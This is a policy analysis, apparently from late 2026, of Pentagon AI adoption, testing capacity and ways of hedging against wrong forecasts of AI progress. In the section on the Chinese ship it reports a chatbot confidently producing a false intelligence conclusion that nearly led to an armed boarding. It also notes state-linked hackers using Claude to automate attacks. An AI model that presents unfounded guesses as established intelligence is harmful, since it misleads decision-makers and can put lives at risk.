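On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced the largest organizational change so far, an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the services. It would be the 12th combatant command, a headquarters that controls forces from several services. The Pentagon wants to open it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on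 December 2 that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for the work.

The Army did not wait for Congress. Its vice chief of staff was told in a memo dated October 1 to set up a matching Army command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). The Army is making it out of the organization that develops its ideas about future war, according to *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026). That is risky if the forecast might be wrong, because officers whose job is to ask how the Army should fight will find it harder to recommend fewer robots than planned when their command is named for autonomy.

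*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a letter in which the new command's founders promise to judge themselves by how fast an operational problem gets a working solution in the field, adding that "urgency does not excuse imprecision." This is a fairly good measure because the solution need not involve AI. In principle, it could be a better radio or more infantry. If AI advanced quickly, the command would give somebody the authority to spread a new ability across the services. But it would be slow to undo if AI disappointed. The Pentagon took 17 years to reverse its 2002 decision to fold Space Command into another headquarters.

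### Britain and China

Britain's digital targeting web, for which the government has promised more than £1 billion, relies more on connecting sensors to weapons than on machine judgment. In the official example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation deals with it. If AI progress stalled, people could still sort the data and pass it along the same network, though more slowly.

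The same defense review suggests a riskier equipment mix for the British Army. Crewed vehicles and aircraft would make up 20% of the mix and control the rest. Another 40% would be reusable uncrewed systems, and the last 40% would be shells, missiles and single-use drones. If the reusable systems kept needing close human attention, the crews would have too much to do.

Chinese doctrine relies more on AI than American doctrine does. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military describes a concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, in which AI and large amounts of data help to quickly find weak points in American forces for Chinese units to strike together. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and its military press has criticized officers who cannot judge situations or make decisions. AI is an attractive remedy for this inexperience, so China might suffer more than the United States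 if progress stalls. It might also benefit more if AI advances faster than expected and the Communist Party is willing to let software make decisions that it has been reluctant to leave to officers.

### If AI stalls

Cutting staff is very tempting because the reported savings are so large. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of roughly 2,000. The comparison relies mostly on exercises. If the Army cut a staff from 2,000 to 20 and the AI then reliably handled only 90% of the work, the other 10% would still need about 200 people, ten times as many as the Army had kept.

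The Army could not hire the other 180 from outside. General Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field that withered over two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. By 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. The decline, which AI did not cause, shows how a military can lose a skill without deciding to, because other work seems more important.

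Skills can also fade in people who stay in their jobs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This was not a randomized trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed, but the drop was large for such a short period.

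Some skills survive a lack of practice better than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, even among those who seldom practiced. They had much more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. A review of 53 earlier articles by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) also found that mental skills faded more than physical ones. After more than a year without practice, average performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations, to roughly the 8th percentile of initial performance. Targeting and planning are mostly mental work, so they are probably among the skills that AI would erode fastest.

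A stall would also leave commanders with AI that works well enough for them to trust it more than they should. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments that were always accurate contradicted it.

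A little training may lead people to trust AI too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft with or without advice. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew most. A two-hour course for three million Pentagon staff could therefore move many of them from too little trust to too much.

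The worst known targeting error of the Iran war shows how hard it is to assign blame afterward. An American missile hit an elementary school, killing more than 150 people. CNN's sources, cited by Military Times, said Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people, not AI. Both AI and people can pass on an old mistake, and a faster process leaves less time to notice it.

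### The Chinese ship

Too much trust in AI may have nearly caused an armed confrontation with China in the spring of 2026. CNN first reported this on September 18, based on an account from four unnamed people, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Schuler (2026) gives a fuller summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

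An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off, and two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

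CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the report "almost started a war," but a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. Biddle (2026) went further in his Intercept article, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. The article relies on CNN's reporting without independently confirming it.

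If CNN's sources are right, human review caught the error, but only after aircraft were in the air. The report's familiar format apparently made the chatbot's guess look like the work of several people. A rule that intelligence reports must mark any conclusion that came from AI would have warned readers and taken very little effort to follow. Such a rule would remain useful however much AI improves, because even a very accurate model can be wrong about a particular ship.

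### If AI surprises

Even without AI, commanders sometimes learn what is happening too late to stop it. One night in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American jets for incoming missiles. It fired at two of them within about a minute and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigation's finding that the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. An approval process that slow can't prevent mistakes that happen within a minute.

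Faster AI progress than planners expected would require more decisions to be authorized in advance. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work and often making several requests a second. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. If a later model made most such attacks succeed, defenders would need advance permission to disconnect a network, because an attack could be over before a senior officer had read the request.

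Existing concepts may also not cover the attack. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, and by American estimates destroyed about ten aircraft and damaged others. Russia had expected distance to protect those bases. People helped fly the drones, which limited how many could attack at once. If each drone could find its own target, the number of trucks would set the limit instead.

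Under that kind of pressure, commanders will want to let software fire without human approval. The US Army had good reasons to rely on automation in its Patriot missile batteries before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it prepared for the wrong situation. During the invasion, Patriots shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. Crews would need that trust under heavy missile attack, but Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

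A wrong AI forecast is most dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could speed up escalation and overload leaders with information just when they need to think. This risk requires no further AI progress, so it applies whether progress stalls or surprises planners.

### Ways to keep the old skills and test the new ones

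The cheapest hedge is to switch the AI off during exercises, without warning, and record how much the unit can still do. Once a year is probably not often enough, given how quickly the Polish doctors seem to have lost some of their skill. Exercise staff should also sometimes leave the AI running and feed it false information, because everyone can see that something is wrong when a screen goes blank, but not when the AI produces a confident, false report about a ship's cargo.

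Manual procedures are easy to keep if someone practices them. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars when satellites made it seem unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015 because of concern about cyberattacks. One officer with a sextant can replace one machine, but a headquarters that has shrunk from 2,000 people to 20 can do only about 1% of its former work by hand. It therefore also needs a plan for what to stop doing. For example, it could decide in peacetime which targets it would still check by hand and which it would leave alone.

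The equivalent hedge against surprises is an exercise against an opponent with better AI. Two projects in Hegseth's memo could help. In Swarm Forge, elite units try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry uses AI to improve the military's simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that also have AI. Umpires can imitate the AI of 2030, which nobody has yet, by showing the opposing side where every submarine is or giving it three moves for each American one.

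Organizers of war games find it hard to let the opponent win. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that cost about $250 million, a retired Marine general named Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. Thousands of troops were waiting to practice the rest of the exercise, so the organizers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. But those changes let the Pentagon ignore the kind of warning the exercise was meant to provide. An exercise meant to reveal surprises should end, or start again under the same rules, when the opponent wins.

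Small experimental units protect against both errors, because the rest of the force can wait for their results before changing. In 1963 the Army formed a test division to find out whether troops could fight mainly from helicopters. By 1965 it was convinced, and it sent a full division organized that way to Vietnam. If the idea had failed, the Army would have had to rebuild only one division, whereas its 1957 reorganization into battle groups had changed every division. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a regional command that could play a similar role for AI. However, experimental units tend to get the best people and the newest equipment, so an ordinary unit should repeat the trial before the rest of the force reorganizes.

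### The case against half measures

Some advocates of military AI think this caution would produce the worst of both worlds. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* argues that AI agents change how a force should sense, decide and act, so doctrine, command, staffs and training must change together. The company sells AI to the military, but others make a similar point. The editors of West Point's Modern War Journal (2026) write that "Technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability." CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system, with its own doctrine and training.

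The argument is strongest where a person has to approve each of a machine's recommendations. If ten people were on duty to check a thousand targets in 24 hours, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. At 5,000 targets a day, a figure that Kane and Chaudhry take from a book about Maven, each would get less than three minutes. Central Command had more than ten people and had surely prepared many targets before the war. But at some pace, reviewers slow the machine down without having enough time to catch its mistakes.

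Experiments give this some support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Adding a person helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. Few of the experiments resembled combat, and all predate mid-2023.

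These findings are evidence against putting a hurried person into every decision, but not against keeping some units and jobs free of AI. A military can adopt AI fully where tests show that it beats people and leave it out where they show the reverse, so that neither a stall nor a surprise affects everything at once. A ship's crew might let software fire at incoming missiles in the open ocean, where no friendly aircraft are near and a person would be too slow to help. But they should want a person to read the original intelligence before they board a Chinese freighter, because taking an hour to check the manifest would do little harm.

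## What a wrong forecast does to safety investment

Commanders can divide jobs between people and AI in this way only if somebody has tested the AI at each job. Safety investment pays for those tests, as well as for assurance (collecting evidence that a system will keep behaving reliably), security against theft and sabotage of models, and staff who can judge vendors' claims. Planners decide how much of this to buy partly from their forecast of AI progress, so a wrong forecast can leave them with too little or the wrong kind.

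### Why testing starts before the model arrives

Hegseth's January memo allows 30 days between a model's public release and its use. The Pentagon can't hire evaluators or set up a drone test range in that time. Evaluators need a security clearance, a good understanding of AI and some knowledge of the military job, and a test range needs airspace, instruments and permission to jam radio signals.

Common standards take even longer. Courtney found that each service sets its own rules on how many trials a tester must run and which attacks to try, so two services can disagree about whether the same results are good enough. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI also requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so someone has to collect and label that test data, preferably before there is a model to test.

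The trials themselves also take time. If a system completes n varied trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about

3 / n

METR needs about 300 tasks to measure 99% reliability. Showing 99.9% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial took an hour of an expert's time, one person would need a year and a half to run them all. When a new model replaces the old one, testers have to repeat much of that work.

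A month's warning is far too short for any of this work, so under the timing rule in assumption-based planning, the Pentagon has to start early.

### Three people and 378 uses

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for making its AI safe and trustworthy. In 2023, the Pentagon authorized 10 positions for the office that runs the program, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The office had filled only three of them by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees the program.

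The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by the same month, and officials thought the true number was higher. If each use took one person a week to review, three people would need almost two and a half years to review them all, and ten would need about nine months. The office doesn't have to review every use, because the services and agencies carry out most of the program. But it writes their guidance, and the council where they were supposed to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

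GAO also asked 10 services and agencies about one AI system each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Air Force said vendors revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models. Ten systems are too few to represent the department, and the answers date from the summer of 2025.

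The AI office views its restructuring more favorably. Andrew Mapes, an official there, said the move to the Pentagon's research and engineering branch had "freed us up to move much more quickly," according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He was talking about carrying out the AI strategy, so he and GAO could both be right.

### The operational testing office

Most military AI will reach units as part of a larger system, such as a drone or a radar. Since 1983 the Pentagon has had an independent office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether new weapons work before troops receive them. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. About 20 were already vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A letter from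 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the cut in the testing office's budget at almost 80%.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 positions by January 2026. The cyber team is nearly back to its old size, with nine positions instead of 10, but the land warfare team has five instead of 19. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, the number of programs per civilian position rose from about two to almost four.

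Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. The larger gap is in oversight of the Pentagon's fast route for new weapons. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The reorganization also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

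The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, or programs in fields they did not know. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not report a confirmed case.

### What Congress ordered in Section 1533

Congress tried to build some of the missing capacity through the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), as copied in the online AI policy archive AGORA, requires the Pentagon to set up a team, led by its chief AI officer, to write a single method for assessing AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, documentation and security.

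| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name organizations to lead on AI in each field |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment method |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

Only the first deadline had passed by early December 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the team exists, though it may have told Congress privately. The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each step. If it never completed a step, it would not have to brief them, and members of Congress who had heard nothing would have to ask whether it had.

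The schedule is slow relative to AI progress. Between the act's passage and the last deadline, the time horizon of the best AI would grow about 11-fold at the seven-month doubling rate and about 70-fold at the four-month rate. Courtney thinks the method will come too late for Hegseth's leading projects, which are already under way. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold make a similar criticism in *The NDAA* (2026), and point out that in June President Trump gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its buying rules so it could adopt new models quickly. The updated rules were therefore due in early October, eight months before the method for assessing what the Pentagon buys.

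The requirement to assess systems also has a gap. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, and systems still in research don't count. A chatbot for three million staff would meet the user threshold, but an AI that 40 specialists use to break into enemy networks would not. Basumallik and colleagues note that the most powerful systems may have very few users.

Congress let the team choose the standards because a test written into law would soon be out of date. But Hegseth's board for removing barriers could presumably waive those standards. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, expects that the Pentagon might carry out the section with less emphasis on safety than its wording suggests.

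### Old models, new enemies

If AI progress stalled, the models in service at the time might stay there for years, and testing them would become more valuable. Suppose a $2 million evaluation finds a fault that would otherwise cost $100,000 a month. The evaluation would save $600,000 if the Pentagon replaced the model after six months, and $6 million if it kept the model for five years. It would pay for itself after 20 months, which is a long time for a frontier model to stay in use today but would be a short time in a plateau.

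Testers would also have time to run the 3,000 trials, but enemies would have just as long to study the same model. Courtney quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, as acknowledging that attacks on AI are more numerous and powerful than the available defenses. An enemy could also change its vehicles or camouflage, so a model that recognized them well in 2028 might do badly in 2031 even if its software stayed the same. A plateau would so increase the need to keep checking systems after fielding.

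If AI progress plateaued, some safety work could wait. The Pentagon would have less immediate use for ways to supervise an AI that runs a campaign for months, or to test one that is better than its testers at finding flaws in the test. But stopping this work entirely would assume that the plateau will last. A few researchers could keep it going until there was better evidence about whether it would.

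### When the evaluators become the bottleneck

If a much stronger model appeared unexpectedly, commanders would want it immediately, especially if a rival had something similar. The existing tests might be too easy to show where it fails, as METR found when models completed its hardest tasks. Evaluators would have to write harder tests while everyone waited for the results.

Suppose the Pentagon had enough evaluators for four full assessments a year, and 20 programs asked to switch to the new model. Either the last program would wait five years or, if all 20 switched in the first year, 16 would do so without a full assessment. Emergency money would not help much at first, because AI companies would probably be hiring the same people, and experienced evaluators would have to stop testing to train new ones.

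Officials would then approve systems they had not properly tested. This could be the right decision for a particular system in a crisis, but they would not know which of the 16 had a dangerous fault. With 10 evaluators instead of three, they could at least examine the riskiest systems first. Filling the seven vacancies in the responsible-AI office would cost about $2 million a year, even at $300,000 each, while the Pentagon requested $46 billion for AI computing.

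### Safety spending that pays either way

The first four investments in the table would be useful whether AI progress falls short of the forecast or exceeds it, while the value of the last two depends much more on the forecast.

| Investment | If AI stalls | If AI surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions based on military work | Show which faults remain in models that stay in service | Give early results on a new model within days |
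| Evaluators with security clearances | Build up knowledge of the same models | Can start on the riskiest systems at once |
| Protection against theft and tampering | Guards a model that stays valuable for years | Keeps a new ability from a rival |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Reveal when enemies have adapted | Reveal faults that hurried tests missed |
| Exhaustive testing of one model | Pays off for years | Loses most of its value within months |
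| Research on controlling much stronger AI | Can mostly wait | Needed before the model arrives |

Existing proposals already cover much of the useful work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon run its own tests on military tasks instead of relying on vendors, and keep testing models after it buys them. The Pentagon could also use other agencies' assessments, since Section 1533 requires a procedure for doing so. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas. Civilian tests won't show whether a model can identify a missile launcher, but they could free military evaluators to test that.

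A draft of the 2027 defense act from the House Armed Services Committee would set up a program to report, track and fix AI incidents. A Senate bill would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models, report thefts within 72 hours and disclose worrying behavior (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

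Such reports are useful only to a department that can understand them. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. Bot Mutiny notes that GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staff were still open in May 2026. Until the Pentagon knows who its AI staff are, it can't easily tell how many evaluators it lacks.

Hegseth's own strategy also needs evaluators, because he made a model's "objectivity" one of the main criteria for buying it. Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks in its *Tech leader* what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions. If the Pentagon can't measure objectivity, it will have to rely on the vendor's claims.

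### The case for speed

The people who want to move faster also want to save lives. In November 2025, according to Defense News, Hegseth said he wanted to accept more "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk." In other words, he would rather buy some equipment that fails than leave troops without equipment that could protect them. Suppose a unit loses four soldiers a month to drones, and a new AI-guided jammer would halve that. Delaying the jammer for a six-month test would lead to 12 more deaths. The test would be justified only if it led to repairs that saved more than 12 lives.

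Critics of testing can also point out that it often prepares forces for the wrong war. A test range can't fully imitate an enemy who changes radio frequencies every week. In 2021, the Navy skipped much of the usual process when it set up Task Force 59 to try commercial robot boats in the Middle East, and it learned a great deal by doing so. According to Courtney, the boats used AI to spot unusual activity at sea, and the task force greatly shortened the time between finding a need and trying a solution.

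A slow test of an AI model may be worse than useless, because the model's successor can appear before the test ends, while a rival that skips the test learns from real use.

Hegseth has some support in Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in November 2026 that the year's military operations had exposed the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology. The act that contains Section 1533 also creates an alternative route meant to make testing new software more agile. And the testing office may have had some waste. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work there, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

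### What testers say in reply

Much of the delay comes from leaving tests until the end. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start, test in repeated rounds and make more use of digital twins (computer models of real systems). The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. If early testing cut the jammer's final test from six months to one, the delay would lead to two deaths instead of 12.

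Field use also reveals fewer faults than it seems to. An AI that overlooks a missile launcher in a photograph leaves no sign of its mistake, unlike a drone that crashes. Somebody has to check a sample of the AI's work, and three of the 10 organizations in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would be monitoring their AI. An enemy who found a way to fool the system would also have good reason to keep it secret until an important battle.

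Task Force 59 was a small experiment with boats that could fail without doing much harm. It is weak evidence for giving a new model to the whole department within 30 days, because a fault would reach every user at once. The argument for speed is strongest when troops are already under attack and the equipment is cheap and can be tried by one unit first, and much weaker for a planning tool in peacetime.

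Testing can also make adoption faster, since skipping months of testing saves no time if soldiers then leave the tool switched off. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy about AI. Courtney mentions the cost of programs that troops rejected because poor testing had not shown them how far to trust the system.

### Evidence that could settle it

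The disagreement is partly about facts the Pentagon could collect. Hegseth's judgment about imperfect alignment depends on how many months testing adds and how many serious failures it prevents. GAO reviewed the testing office's capacity for oversight, but not whether weapons now reach units sooner. If they don't, the cuts reduced scrutiny for little benefit beyond the savings.

The testing office oversaw 15 of the fast route's programs and did not oversee about 95 others. In a few years, Congress could ask which group reached units sooner, how many serious faults troops found in each, and how long the repairs took. The office probably chose the more important or difficult programs, so a simple count would make oversight look worse than it is, and auditors would have to compare similar weapons instead.

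They could also check whether an ordinary test would have caught each serious fault that troops report. Hegseth would have the better argument if most of the faults depended on enemy behavior that no tester could have predicted, and the testers would if most would have appeared in the first week on a test range. This check requires records that many programs may not keep. Congress asked the testing office to report within 60 days of the 2026 spending act on how the reorganization had affected its work, but the office had not submitted the report as of May 2026.

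### Cut when AI is slow, cut when AI is fast

Even good evidence may not protect the safety budget, because officials can find a reason to cut it whether AI progress looks fast or slow. When progress looks fast, testing seems like an obstacle. Kraus reports that Hegseth has said his barrier board will target "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities." When progress looks slow, officials can say that dangerous systems are far off and current ones are familiar.

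The Pentagon has so far made only the first argument, because AI hasn't stalled since its responsible-AI program began. But militaries have often cut protection that seemed unnecessary at the time, as the Army did with short-range air defense after the Cold War.

Even modest cuts add up. If the testing office started with 45 positions and lost 15% of those remaining each year, it would have about 20 after five years, whether officials had called the testers unnecessary or obstructive. The office could not rebuild quickly if the forecast changed, because training a replacement takes much longer than cutting a position.

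Congress could limit this by setting a minimum number of evaluators in law. The law already gives the testing office duties, but Hegseth was able to cut the staff who perform them. GAO has asked lawmakers to consider whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing. A legal minimum would protect some jobs that had become redundant, but at a few hundred thousand dollars each, keeping them would be a small waste compared with having no one to test a new model when it arrived.

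## Choosing hedges and working out their cost

A few evaluators cost little, so they are an easy hedge to approve. Most hedges cost much more and compete with other programs for money. A squadron kept as insurance against an AI stall uses pilots, fuel and hangars that could go to a drone program, and in many futures nobody will need it. Decision theorists have several rules for judging whether such a hedge is worth its price, and the rules sometimes give different answers.

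An invented example shows where they differ. An armed service can commit fully to AI, retiring older forces quickly to pay for it. It can keep its older forces and buy little AI. Or it can adopt AI in stages, retiring each old unit only after its replacement has worked. The table shows the losses by 2032, in billions of dollars, if AI progress stalls, follows its trend or brings a surprise. The losses include wasted spending and the cost of closing any gap the choice left.

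| Choice | Stall | Trend | Surprise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in on AI | 12 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Keep older forces | 3 | 9 | 20 | 15 |
| Staged adoption | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

### Expected cost

The most familiar rule is to multiply each loss by its probability, add up the results and pick the lowest total. Let s be the chance of a stall, and suppose the planner splits the remaining chance equally between trend and surprise. The expected costs of going all in and of staged adoption are

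All in: 12s + (1 − s) × (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 + 8.5s

Staged: 5s + (1 − s) × (4 + 8)/2 = 6 − s

The two average costs are equal when 9.5s = 2.5, so s is about 26%. Going all in is cheaper on average only if a stall is less likely than that. By the same method, keeping older forces is the cheapest choice only if a stall is more than about 81% likely.

Turning the calculation around this way is useful when experts disagree. Two advisers who put the chance of a stall at 30% and 60% should both choose staged adoption on these figures. The formulas also give the price of the hedge. At a 10% chance of a stall, staged adoption costs $5.9 billion on average and going all in costs $4.35 billion, so the service would pay about $1.55 billion for protection. The expected cost of staged adoption stays between $5 billion and $6 billion however likely a stall is, while that of going all in ranges from $3.5 billion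 to $12 billion.

Expected cost works well for decisions that a department makes many times, when past records supply the probabilities and the department can absorb the losses. Choosing between yearly and five-year software contracts is a good example. Expected cost works less well for a single large bet. The country will go through 2032 only once, so a low average cost across possible outcomes does little to help a service that has retired its pilots if AI progress then stalls.

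### Least maximum regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that needs no probabilities. The planner finds the lowest loss in each column, which is 3 for a stall, 2 for the trend and 5 for a surprise, and subtracts it from every loss in that column to get the regrets. Going all in has regrets of 9, 0 and 0, keeping older forces has 0, 7 and 15, and staged adoption has 2, 2 and 3. The planner then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is staged adoption, with a largest regret of 3, compared with 9 for going all in and 15 for keeping older forces.

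Staged adoption is the best choice overall because it never costs much more than the cheapest option in any of the three futures, although it is never the cheapest itself. This is usually what people want from a hedge.

The rule suits decisions under deep uncertainty in which planners can still agree on a short list of futures and on rough losses. It has a flaw, though, because regret depends on which options are listed. Suppose staged adoption lost 13 in a surprise instead of 8. Its largest regret would be 8, still below the 9 for going all in. Now suppose somebody removes the older forces from the options because nobody meant to choose them. The lowest available loss in a stall rises from 3 to 5, the largest regret of going all in falls to 7, and the rule now favors going all in. An official who controls the list of options can therefore influence the answer without changing any estimates,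 so reviewers should ask what else the planners considered.

### Which numbers matter

Every figure in such a table is a guess, so the planner should find out which guesses change the answer. The split of probability between trend and surprise hardly affects it. The 26% threshold would fall to 22% if a surprise were impossible and rise to 30% if the trend were impossible.

The loss from committing fully to AI and then seeing progress stall matters much more. If it were 20 instead of 12, the threshold would drop to 14%. If it were 8, the threshold would rise to 45%. That loss depends mostly on how fast the service could bring back retired aircraft, skills and suppliers, which its own personnel and logistics staff can study now. A month of that work would probably improve the decision more than another month of argument about when superintelligence will arrive.

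Whether staged adoption has the least maximum regret depends most on the estimate of its loss in a surprise. If the other figures stay the same, it is no longer the best choice by this measure once that loss reaches 14.

These figures are all in dollars, but some military losses can't be measured that way. A planner can estimate the cost of replacing a submarine, but can't put a dollar value on the harm done if an enemy knew where every submarine was. In such cases it is safer to set a limit that no plan may exceed and compare costs only among the plans that stay within it.

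### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where planners doubt even their short list of futures. Danzig quotes their complaint that choosing a few scenarios to stand for a complex future is "ultimately arbitrary." They have a computer generate hundreds to millions of futures by varying the inputs, and they would rather include some implausible ones than leave out one that matters.

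The analyst starts with a few candidate plans and runs each through all the futures. The next step is to look for what the failures have in common. In the example above, simple algebra is enough. Let L be the loss from going all in when AI stalls, and S the loss from staged adoption when AI surprises. With the other numbers fixed and L at least 6, staged adoption has the smaller maximum regret whenever

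S < L + 2

With dozens of inputs, nobody could find such a boundary by hand, so the computer searches for it. The analyst then changes the plan to remove the weakness and runs it again. Officials have to discuss likelihood only at the end, when the question has narrowed to whether the group of futures in which this plan fails is likely enough to worry about.

The method is used to find a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures, so somebody has to define "acceptable". If the service can bear a loss of up to $8 billion, staged adoption is the only choice that passes in all three futures. If it can bear only $6 billion, staged adoption fails in a surprise, and no choice passes in all three. The planner would then go back and improve the plan.

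Robust decision making is worth the effort for large, long-lived commitments, such as a fleet or a network of data centers, when a department has months for analysis and a model that roughly describes the consequences. It can't fix a bad model. If the model leaves out the time needed to retrain crews, every run will too. For a decision due next week, a three-column table is less misleading than a hurried simulation.

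### Paying to decide later

Staged adoption fails the $6 billion test because the service would be slow to catch up after a surprise. A real option (an option on equipment or projects instead of shares) could fix that.

Suppose the service pays $0.5 billion now to speed up adoption later if it needs to. The money buys a second production line, tested interfaces and some trained crews. If this cuts the loss in a surprise from 8 to 5, the new losses, including the price, are 5.5 in a stall, 4.5 on trend and 5.5 in a surprise. The plan now passes the $6 billion test everywhere, and its largest regret falls from 3 to 2.5. On expected cost, the option pays for itself when

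3 × (chance of a surprise) > 0.5

or when a surprise is more than about 17% likely.

Real options suit decisions that planners can split into stages, with useful information arriving between them. They lose most of their value if the information comes too late. A production line that takes four years to start is no help against a rival who needs only one year. Planners who calculate an option's value also assume that somebody will use it. An official who has paid for the ability to change course may still refuse to do so, especially after defending the original plan to Congress.

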